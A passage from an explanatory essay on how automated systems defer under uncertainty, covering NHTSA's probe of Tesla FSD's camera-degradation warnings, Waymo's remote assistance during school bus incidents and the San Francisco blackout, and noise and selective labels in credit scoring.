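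Tesla's system does warn drivers when a camera is obviously impaired. According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, a blocked camera triggers an alert on the touchscreen, and FSD may perform worse or become unavailable. Motor1's *The Entire Windshield is Blocked and Blinded* describes a Cybertruck owner who got such an alert in a snowstorm, when he could already see the problem. A Tesla driver writing for CleanTechnica (2026) had also found that FSD would warn him or would not switch on in some weather. Partial impairment is harder to detect, because a hazy picture can still look like an ordinary road.

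### The crashes under investigation

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 because of four crashes. In each, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), a Tesla with FSD switched on had entered an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or something similar reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and FSD's general ability to respond properly to poor visibility.

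In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, including the fatal one. The alleged defect is now the degradation detection system's failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings where the system missed the impairment or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

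The agency describes these as concerns and has not established a defect. There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

The nine crashes also cannot establish a failure rate. A warning that works usually leaves no crash report, so the investigation's records include few of the system's successes. Calculating a rate would require knowing how often FSD met poor visibility and how often it then warned the driver early enough.

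### Tesla's account

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla's analysis indicated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean that it would have prevented them. Tesla did not identify a likely effect in the other six. Like Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, the analysis tested a fix on events that the company already knew about. NHTSA's concern extends to the updated system, although in March 2026 the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

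Tesla has also pointed to a change in how FSD uses its cameras. According to NHTSA's summary of the investigation's first stage, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability on an earnings call in April 2025. Tesla said it eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The capability is meant to use the camera chip's raw light readings, without the processing that turns them into a picture for people. This could help against low sun if the processing washes out detail that the chip recorded. It is less promising for fog and dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens.

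Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended using only cameras. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him as saying that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the ratio of useful signal to noise. He also cites cost. On an April 2025 call, transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he estimated that a Tesla costs 20 to 25% as much as a car from Waymo, a robotaxi company that uses more expensive sensors. His point about noise has some merit, because a false radar echo can make a car brake unnecessarily, and software that receives conflicting readings has to determine which to use.

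Outsiders cannot check most of Tesla's evidence. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of the company's answers secret permanently, arguing that disclosure would help competitors and that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear its brand. A later reply has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In April 2026, a federal judge ruled in a case brought by the Washington Post that Tesla's crash narratives and software version data qualify as confidential, according to *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), published by Mealey's. Without the version data, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell which warning software a crashed car was running or test the estimate of three in nine.

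### The July 2026 questions

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further questions on 2 July 2026. In several of them, it treats the warning system as a classifier that can itself be wrong. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks about two versions, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it asks how many training and test examples contain fog, glare or dust, where Tesla set the cut-off, and how often the system was right, raised a false alarm or missed a real impairment. It also asks what confidence value triggers each alert and which conditions the system cannot recognise.

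NHTSA also wants details of every change since April 2023 that aimed to reduce needless braking or slowing in poor visibility, including any effect on the number of real hazards missed. Uber's one-second braking delay involved the same trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards.

The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and what tests Tesla ran to see whether drivers notice it. NHTSA also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception. The document's contents are not public, and its title is weak evidence of what Tesla knew.

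NHTSA's request also includes fifteen examples of public messages from Tesla and Musk, and NHTSA asks whether such messages are accurate and whether they imply more capability than the system has. On social media, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". However, Tesla warns on another page of the manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, that direct sun, fog and other causes of low visibility "can significantly degrade performance". The public messages matter for deferral because a driver who believes them has less reason to prepare to take over when fog appears.

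Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include the details of each crash, the software changes, the alert design and the photon-counting evidence. NHTSA has since announced no recall or defect finding, and the investigation remains open.

### A monitor that looks through the same cameras

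A monitor adds little protection if it fails in the same situations as the system it monitors. The chance of an unwarned failure is the chance that perception fails multiplied by the chance that the monitor misses the problem when perception fails. That second chance can be very different from the monitor's average miss rate.

Suppose that cars drive into fog 10,000 times, that the perception system fails to detect the vehicle ahead in 100 of those encounters, and that the monitor misses the fog in 500, or 5%. If the failures are independent, the driver will get no warning in about five of the 100 encounters in which perception fails. But the haze that hides a vehicle may also cause the monitor to classify the road as clear and empty. If the monitor misses the fog in half of the encounters in which perception fails, the driver will get no warning in 50 of them. The monitor's overall miss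 rate could still be 5%, so a test that reported only the overall rate would not reveal the difference.

The crashes NHTSA describes fit this pattern, because FSD lost track of a vehicle or never detected it, and warned the driver late or not at all. But they don't prove it. Crashes are more likely when perception and the warning system both fail, so a collection of crashes will contain many double failures even if the two fail independently. Testing for the pattern would require the monitor's miss rate across all perception failures, including those that ended safely.

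Engineers usually address this problem by giving the monitor information from another source. Radar waves pass through fog and dust much better than visible light, so radar could detect a vehicle that the cameras had lost. A disagreement between radar and cameras could trigger a warning without radar having to control the car. This would partly meet Musk's objection, although false echoes would cause false warnings. Some glare can be predicted without an extra sensor, by using the time and the car's position and heading to calculate when the car will face a low sun.

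Tesla also relies on the driver as a partly independent monitor, and its manual tells drivers to watch the road at all times. Drivers can usually see fog but can't tell how much it has impaired the software, and NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. Glare is a harder case because low sun can dazzle the driver and the cameras at the same time.

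### How early a warning has to come

Even a monitor that caught every impairment would be useless if it warned the driver too late. Takeover time is how long a driver needs to respond to a request or a hazard and resume control. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, many of them in simulators, and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 65 mph travels about 78 metres in that time, before it begins to slow.

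Some drivers need much longer to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had people resume control in a simulator when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who were only monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds for those reading, and the slowest took more than 25 seconds. People react faster when they see danger, so these figures probably overstate the delay in an emergency. FSD drivers are also supposed to be watching the road, but automation complacency contributed to the Tempe crash, so some may not be.

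The table shows how fast a car travelling at 65 mph would be going when it hit a stationary object, for different warning times. The warning time is how long the car would take to reach the object without braking. The speeds are based on firm braking at 7 m/s², which stops the car in about 60 metres, and don't include the time the brakes take to build up.

| Warning time | Driver takes 2.7 seconds | Driver takes 6.1 seconds |
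|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 65 mph | 65 mph |
| 3 seconds | 60 mph | 65 mph |
| 4 seconds | 40 mph | 65 mph |
| 5 seconds | Stops in time | 65 mph |
| 7 seconds | Stops in time | 49 mph |
| 9 seconds | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A five-second warning lets the average driver avoid the collision, but a three-second warning makes almost no difference. NHTSA has not published the warning times in the nine crashes, but an alert "immediately before the crash" would presumably fall in the top rows of the table. If the vehicle ahead is moving at 35 mph, the gap closes at only 30 mph, and the average driver needs about 3.7 seconds of warning instead of 4.8.

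The delay begins before the driver reacts, because the system first has to recognise the impairment and then decide to issue an alert. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long each step takes. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner after a sound or a vibration than after a purely visual request. This makes the removal of the chime a concern, although their result comes from takeover requests in general and not from Tesla's alert.

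Drivers may learn to ignore earlier warnings, because most stretches of fog or glare contain no hidden hazard. If one in 1,000 does, a system that correctly detects every impairment will still give 999 warnings with no hazard for every one with a hazard. The car could instead slow down as its view gets worse. At 45 mph, the average driver needs about 83 metres to react and stop, compared with 139 metres at 65 mph. Slowing gives the driver more time even if the alert goes unnoticed, but it also raises the risk that someone behind, in the same fog, will hit the car. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether FSD brakes, slows or steers before it hands control back in poor visibility.

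## Waymo's questions to remote staff: school buses and the San Francisco blackout

Tesla's system hands control to a driver in the car. Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, so when the software is unsure about a situation, it sends a question to a person in a remote centre. Waymo calls this form of deferral remote assistance and uses it on a large scale. Two events in the winter of 2025–26 exposed different limits. In Austin, Texas, a car stopped for a school bus and sent a sensible question about it, but a remote worker answered incorrectly. In San Francisco, a power cut led so many cars to send questions at once that the staff fell behind, and stopped cars added to the traffic jams.

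### How remote assistance works

The software controls the steering, brakes and speed throughout, and the remote agent only gives information or advice. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), a car in an ambiguous situation sends a request, which Waymo's system matches with a free agent certified for that kind of question. The agent replies, then returns to a pool to wait for a request from any other car. Nobody watches a particular car continuously. An agent may only need to check whether a cabin is clean, or may need to suggest a path around an obstacle.

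The software can reject an agent's advice. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a path, but the car waited before taking it because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. The cars also send requests as an extra check when they could confidently proceed, and the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. Counting requests would therefore overstate how much the cars depend on people.

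Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. About half of the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. The average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". Most of that time is the agent's response, because the signal typically takes only 0.15 seconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre and 0.25 seconds for one abroad. The February ratio may no longer hold, because the fleet has since grown. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026.

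Senator Edward J. Markey, a member of the Senate committee that oversees transport, had put the same questions to seven companies. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests reveals little about how well its software performs, that requests per mile have fallen, and that the details are trade secrets. The first point is reasonable, given how many requests resolve themselves. But the safety of deferral depends on how often agents wrongly answer the questions that reach them, and Waymo has not published that figure either.

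### A good question and a wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop and stay stopped. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

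The Waymo car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

The software's uncertainty was justified, and so was its fallback. The car was stopped, as the law required, and had no passenger to delay. The agent's answer made the situation worse. The car would not have needed an answer if it had waited until the bus pulled in its stop arms.

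The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No" or determined a probable cause. Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed unsafe advice. The agent's location makes the first two explanations less likely, because Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines and the usual delay to an American centre is a fraction of a second. The third question points to a limit on the software's ability to reject advice. The software can check a suggested path against the car's sensors and find a cyclist there, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer about a bus's signals, because it requested that answer when its own reading was in doubt.

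The software could still weigh an agent's answer against its own evidence. Suppose it puts the chance that the signals are active at 70%, and that agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", that chance falls to 0.7 × 0.05 divided by (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95), or about 11%. If passing an active school bus is 100 times as harmful as another half minute of needless waiting, the car should wait whenever the chance is above about 1%, so one "No" would not justify driving on. A second agent's "No" would lower the chance to about 0.6% if the agents' errors were independent, but the drop would be smaller if the same unclear picture misled both.

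A bare "No" from a remote agent hides any doubt the agent has, just as a hard label hides a classifier's uncertainty. An agent who could reply "probably not, but the view is poor" would give the software a reason to keep the car stopped. Waymo's published documents don't show whether its agents can express doubt this way, or how the software combines their answers with its own estimate.

### The school bus incidents without a recorded question

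Most of the documented incidents seem to have a different cause. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a news report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car that approached a stopped bus from a side street on 22 September, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side while students were getting off nearby. It mentions no request to remote staff.

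Waymo gave its explanation in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes a rule against blocking priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November.

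In these cases the cars had usually recognised the bus and begun to yield to it. The software then made a wrong prediction about what the bus needed and acted on it. This was in effect a confident error, although the filing includes no confidence scores. Better recognition of school buses would not have helped, and neither would a remote agent, because nothing would have prompted the software to consult one.

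The filing doesn't prove that these cars sent no questions. Waymo's cars often send a request and then resolve the matter themselves, so a car could have sent a question about a bus and moved off before anyone replied. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. It also asked when each car involved had requested help, and for video of any assistance given. Of the incidents that the NHTSA and NTSB documents describe individually, only the one on 12 January has a recorded question and answer.

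### The recall and its results

Waymo installed a software fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. With the fix, avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus. On 10 December, the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

By late November, Austin's school district had documented 19 illegal passes and asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's head of defect investigations (Topka, 2025). Waymo declined, believing its recent fixes were sufficient, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district was in effect asking Waymo to abstain from a whole class of situations. If the cars are off the road when school buses are running, nobody has to trust a confidence score or a remote agent. Waymo would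 have lost a few hours of service on school days.

The violations continued, and the district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The pace may have slowed, with five more violations in about seven weeks, but those weeks included the winter holiday. Waymo told a local television station that its performance had improved materially since the update. It also described working with the district to collect data on the buses' light patterns in different conditions, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

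In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix did not end the problem, but it may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and almost a year had passed since. If 20 incidents had happened in those two months and 30 in the following ten, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%.

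The actual totals are confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March". Citations are an incomplete measure because someone has to see the violation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman points out that Austin has many reports mainly because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta's reports depend on witnesses.

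NHTSA's query will also examine the causes of the later incidents, which determine whether more deferral would help. If the cars kept moving off on their own, Waymo needs to make its software flag uncertainty more often around school buses. But if remote agents kept giving wrong answers, sending them more questions would only produce more violations.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there. The law requires human drivers to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, and Waymo's software does the same. But the software sometimes also sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed.

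According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The requests piled up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they made the congestion worse. Waymo paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

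Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* describes cars standing at intersections with their hazard lights blinking while tow trucks spent hours removing them. Mayor Daniel Lurie had heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles, so he phoned Waymo's chief executive to have them cleared. Several experts initially suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' phone connection to the remote centres, but Waymo later said that its staff had received too many requests to answer promptly.

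The 7,000 crossings show that the software could handle a dark signal, and most of its requests for confirmation may have been unnecessary. Waymo has not said how many requests the cars sent, how many cars got stuck or how long they waited, so outsiders can't calculate how often the system failed.

### How shared doubt creates a queue

A company can staff a remote centre economically because its cars usually have unrelated problems. A van blocking a lane in one district doesn't affect a car across town, so some cars need help while others don't. The company loses that advantage in a blackout, when every car faces the same uncertainty at the same time.

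Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, each of which stops to send remote staff one question an hour on average, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer each question. Twelve agents can answer 1,440 questions an hour, or 120 every five minutes. Ordinary demand is 1,000 an hour, or about 83 every five minutes. If the questions are independent, the five-minute number will usually vary by only about 9 either way. Standard queueing formulas give an average wait of one to two seconds for a free agent.

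Now suppose the power fails, and each moving car stops to ask four more questions an hour about dark signals, for a total of five. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, they would send 5,000 questions an hour, more than three times the 1,440 that the agents can answer. Within ten minutes, about 400 cars would be standing still. The queue would stop growing once about 710 cars were waiting, because the 290 still moving would send only about as many questions as the agents can answer. Each car would then wait about half an hour for an answer.

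| | Questions per hour if all cars kept moving | Cars stopped at any moment | Typical wait for a free agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1,000 | About 9 | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Blackout | 5,000 | About 710 | About 30 minutes |
| Blackout, with 95% of the extra questions removed | 1,200 | About 12 | 6 to 7 seconds |

The company would need at least 42 agents instead of 12 to keep up with the blackout through staffing alone, and most would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. The last row shows the effect of reducing the number of questions instead. The extra questions all arise because the power is out, so the company can confirm the outage once and tell every car. If this removes 95% of the extra questions, the original 12 agents can handle the rest.

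These invented figures leave out some things that would shorten or lengthen a real queue. Cars might resolve many questions while they wait, as Waymo's normally do, but a stopped car can also block others, which then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. He speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests might have added to the delays caused by the staff shortage. In a jam, answering requests in the order they arrive wastes effort, because a car in the middle can't use its answer until the car in front has moved.

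The queue also changes the calculation in Chow's rule, which sets the confidence threshold according to how much harm abstaining does. If agents answer within a few seconds, the software can ask whenever it has the slightest doubt, but the same threshold does more harm than good if the car has to wait half an hour in a live traffic lane. The threshold should therefore depend on how busy the agents are. But a wrong crossing is just as dangerous when the queue is long, so a car that is truly unsure needs somewhere safer to wait, such as a parking space before the intersection.

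### Waymo's changes and the criticism of them

Waymo adopted a version of the shared answer by sending all its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages but no longer suited the size of its fleet. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for police and fire crews, having already trained more than 25,000 of them.

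The new information can reduce needless questions, but a wrong assumption about an outage could affect the whole fleet, while an agent's wrong answer affects only one car. During the San Francisco blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where treating the intersection as a four-way stop would have been wrong. One of Waymo's two recalls in late November 2026 concerned robotaxis that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

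Smith's broader objection is to cars that pause in an active lane while they wait for remote staff, which a human driver would not do. He says such a car arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, one that relies on a person as a backup, whereas a car that keeps driving safely or reaches a safe stopping place is handling the situation itself. Waymo's cars are designed to pull over when they lose a stable connection, but that rule may not help when the connection works and all the remote staff are busy.

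Other companies described fallbacks for this problem in their replies to Markey. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck remain safe if no agent ever answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, monitors how busy its remote staff are and will add staff, move requests to another centre or take robotaxis out of service if necessary. Taking cars off the road before the queue forms loses some fares, but it works even if the company hasn't foreseen what would make the cars ask for help.

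Koopman, the safety researcher who analysed the Cruise crash, told Axios that the blackout was a preview of what an earthquake would bring. He wants Waymo to hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, argued that outages are common enough to plan for: "California loses power all the time." Stalled cars have also taken up emergency services' time in incidents smaller than the blackout. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, a police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo car.

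### The incidents beside the crash record

Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. It has also put its rate of crashes that injure pedestrians at one twelfth of the human benchmark. These comparisons cover the whole system, including any crashes that resulted from an agent's bad advice or a car's long wait.

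Overall crash rates reveal little about how the cars behave around school buses, however. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. Those encounters make up a small part of the more than 4 million miles the fleet drives weekly, so the cars could do badly around buses without much effect on the overall crash rate. An illegal pass also doesn't count as a crash unless the car hits something, and Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour that led to its recall. NHTSA is separately investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

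School Bus Fleet cites a survey estimate that human drivers illegally passed school buses 39.3 million times in a year. A fair comparison with Waymo's cars requires the number of violations per encounter for both. Koopman's rough calculation suggests that Waymo's cars may be ten times worse than human drivers at this task, while Waymo maintains that they are better. NHTSA has asked the company how many times each car has met a stopped school bus, which would supply the missing information for Waymo but not for human drivers.

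A reader who replied to Koopman's article asked whether a few rare weaknesses are acceptable if there are far fewer deaths and injuries overall. They might be if the cars couldn't be safer overall without them, but Waymo could have kept its cars away from Austin's buses at school hours without making them less safe anywhere else. Koopman also doubts that past miles are good evidence about new software. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and the release that made them drive past stopped school buses came the following month.

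## Credit scores: errors the lender cannot see

When a lender refuses someone who would have repaid, nothing reveals the mistake, because there is no loan to repay. By contrast, a camera or a witness may record a self-driving car passing a stopped school bus. The missing outcomes make wrong refusals hard to count and weaken the usual ways of correcting a model.

### From a default probability to a decision

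A credit model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, which in US credit scoring usually means falling at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. The lender approves applicants whose estimated probability is below a cut-off. Suppose the lender gains 100 on a repaid loan and loses 1,000 on a default, the same ratio as in the earlier lending example. If p is the probability of default, the expected profit is 100 − 1,100p, so the cut-off is 9.1%. The lender can also charge a higher interest rate. If that doubled the gain to 200, the cut-off would rise to 16.7%, although the larger payments might cause more defaults.

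Suppose two applicants both have an estimated risk of 8%. One has a long credit history, and the lender can be fairly sure that her true risk is either 7% or 9%. The other got his first credit card last year, and his true risk is equally likely to be 2% or 14%.

| | Long history | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Possible true risk | 7% or 9% | 2% or 14% |
| Expected profit in each case | 23 or 1 | 78 or −54 |
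| Expected profit if the lender approves now | 12 | 12 |
| Expected profit if it learns the true risk first | 12 | 39 |

The wider uncertainty doesn't change the expected profit on a single loan, which is 12 for both applicants, but it makes further information much more valuable. The lender would approve the first applicant at either 7% or 9%, so it gains nothing by learning which is right. It would refuse the second applicant at 14%, so learning his true risk would save it 54 half the time, or 27 on average. A bank statement or a human review would resolve only part of the uncertainty, so it would be worth less than 27.

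The same holds for refusals. If an applicant's estimated risk is 10% but the true risk could be 4% or 16%, the lender expects to lose 10 by approving, so it refuses. Finding out the true risk first would be worth 28. A rule that requests more information only when an estimate is close to the cut-off would treat applicants with long and short credit histories alike.

Uncertainty also matters across many loans if the model makes the same error on many of them. On 10,000 loans to people like the second applicant, the lender would expect to earn 120,000, give or take about 30,000, if the model's errors were unrelated. But if the model had misjudged applicants with short credit histories in general, the lender would either gain about 780,000 or lose about 540,000.

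### Whose scores are noisier

In a Federal Reserve (2026) survey, 54% of Black credit applicants said that in 2025 a lender had refused them or approved less than they requested. This was more than twice the rate for White applicants. Such gaps have several causes, and Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tested whether inaccurate credit scores are one of them. They studied VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score. They linked credit reports on 50 million anonymised US consumers from 2009 to 2017 with property records, lender data and a marketing dataset, from which they inferred race and ethnicity.

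To judge the scores, the researchers needed to know whether refused mortgage applicants would have defaulted. They estimated this from the applicants' other debts, by checking who fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. More than 90% of applicants had some other loan, and among people who did get mortgages, this measure was highly correlated with mortgage default.

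The study's main measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who later defaults has a worse score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes.

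One possible explanation is that the scoring formula fits these groups badly, because the law bars it from using race and most of its training examples come from other people. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. They tried training a separate model for each group and giving the smaller groups equal weight. Neither made much difference to the gap in accuracy.

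Differences in the contents of credit files explained much more, about half of the gap in accuracy. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Files that showed past defaults or little variety in types of loan were also less informative. The other half of the gap came mainly from people with no recorded default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that some of these people's missed payments never reach the credit bureaus and that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict.

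### How noise turns into refusals

A noisy score affects approvals because a careful lender gives it less weight. Suppose that 15% of a group's applicants would default, and that one applicant's score indicates a 5% risk. If the score is precise, the lender might give it 80% of the weight and the group average 20%, and estimate a 7% risk. If the score is noisy and gets only half the weight, the estimate is 10%. With a cut-off of 9.1%, the lender would approve the applicant in the first case and refuse them in the second, even though the score is the same.

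To estimate their model of mortgage lending, Blattner and Nelson needed the default rate of borrowers who had only just qualified. US regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans shortly before an examination. The defaults on those extra loans show how risky borderline borrowers are. The rates were similar for minority borrowers (6.9%) and others (6.3%), so there is little sign that banks held minority applicants to a stricter standard.

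They then simulated what would happen if minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's. Approvals of minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of that increase came from lenders refusing fewer people whom a fully informed lender would have approved. For low-income applicants, the same change raised approvals by only 0.8 points, partly because lenders could also identify more applicants who were too risky. The low-income estimate is less certain because the bank examinations had a weaker effect for that group. All these figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that lenders know how noisy each applicant's score is.

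In another simulation, the lenders saw only the credit score, and the disparity in mistaken refusals grew. This supports the point about the applicant with the short history, because other information helps most when the score is weak.

In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) are more hopeful about better models. They trained a machine-learning model on the credit records of a million US households. Its average AUC was about 0.91, compared with 0.85 for a widely used conventional score. Accuracy improved most for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and the model also beat the conventional score on thin files. They say these results contradict Blattner and Nelson.

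The two findings are partly compatible. A better model can improve predictions for thin files even if predictions for thick files remain more accurate. But the findings conflict on how much the model matters, since Blattner and Nelson's machine-learning models performed only about as well as the commercial score. One study covered mortgage applicants and the other covered consumers in general, so it is hard to say which result would hold for a particular lender.

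### Why wrong refusals persist

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it approves the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it makes overestimates of risk harder to correct than underestimates. If a model puts the default risk of applicants with short credit histories at 6% when the truth is 12%, the lender approves them, sees the defaults, and corrects the next version of the model. If the model puts the risk at 12% when the truth is 6%, the lender refuses them all, so the next training set contains no repayments from this group and retraining preserves the error.

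Someone who can't get a loan also can't build a longer repayment history, so the next lender sees the same thin file.

The missing outcomes can far outnumber the known ones. *Hidden Tails*, a 2026 paper on estimating risk from such data, describes 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. The company issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications, so the repayment outcome is unknown for 86% of the applications. It issued no loans to the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660 or to another 23,097 who had no standardised score. A model trained on LendingClub's loans could still produce a default probability for any of these people, but the loan records contain no outcomes from such applicants to check it against.

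Albanesi and Vamossy cite an official estimate that 11% of US consumers have no credit score, which shuts them out of conventional credit. A missing score is a form of abstention, but when the lender responds by refusing the loan, the applicant is no better off than with a bad score.

A lender's own tests may not reveal the problem, because they use the same approved applicants. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues simulated a lender and knew every applicant's true outcome. Tests on past approvals predicted that about 1.4% of newly approved loans would go bad, but the figure was 21% on a representative set of applicants. Selective labels can therefore also hide wrong approvals when the model scores kinds of applicants that earlier versions rejected.

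### Estimating what refused applicants would have done

Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid and adding those estimates to the training data. Lenders usually can't tell whether it helps, because they don't know the true outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues could check because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. In 66% of these loans, the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the normal way. Its refusals were therefore far better than chance, though some were wrong.

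The table shows how models trained in different ways performed on the random sample. The last column gives the share of bad loans if the lender approved only the safest-looking 20 to 40% of applicants.

| Training data | AUC | Bad loans among approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants only | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Plus all refused applicants, labelled as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
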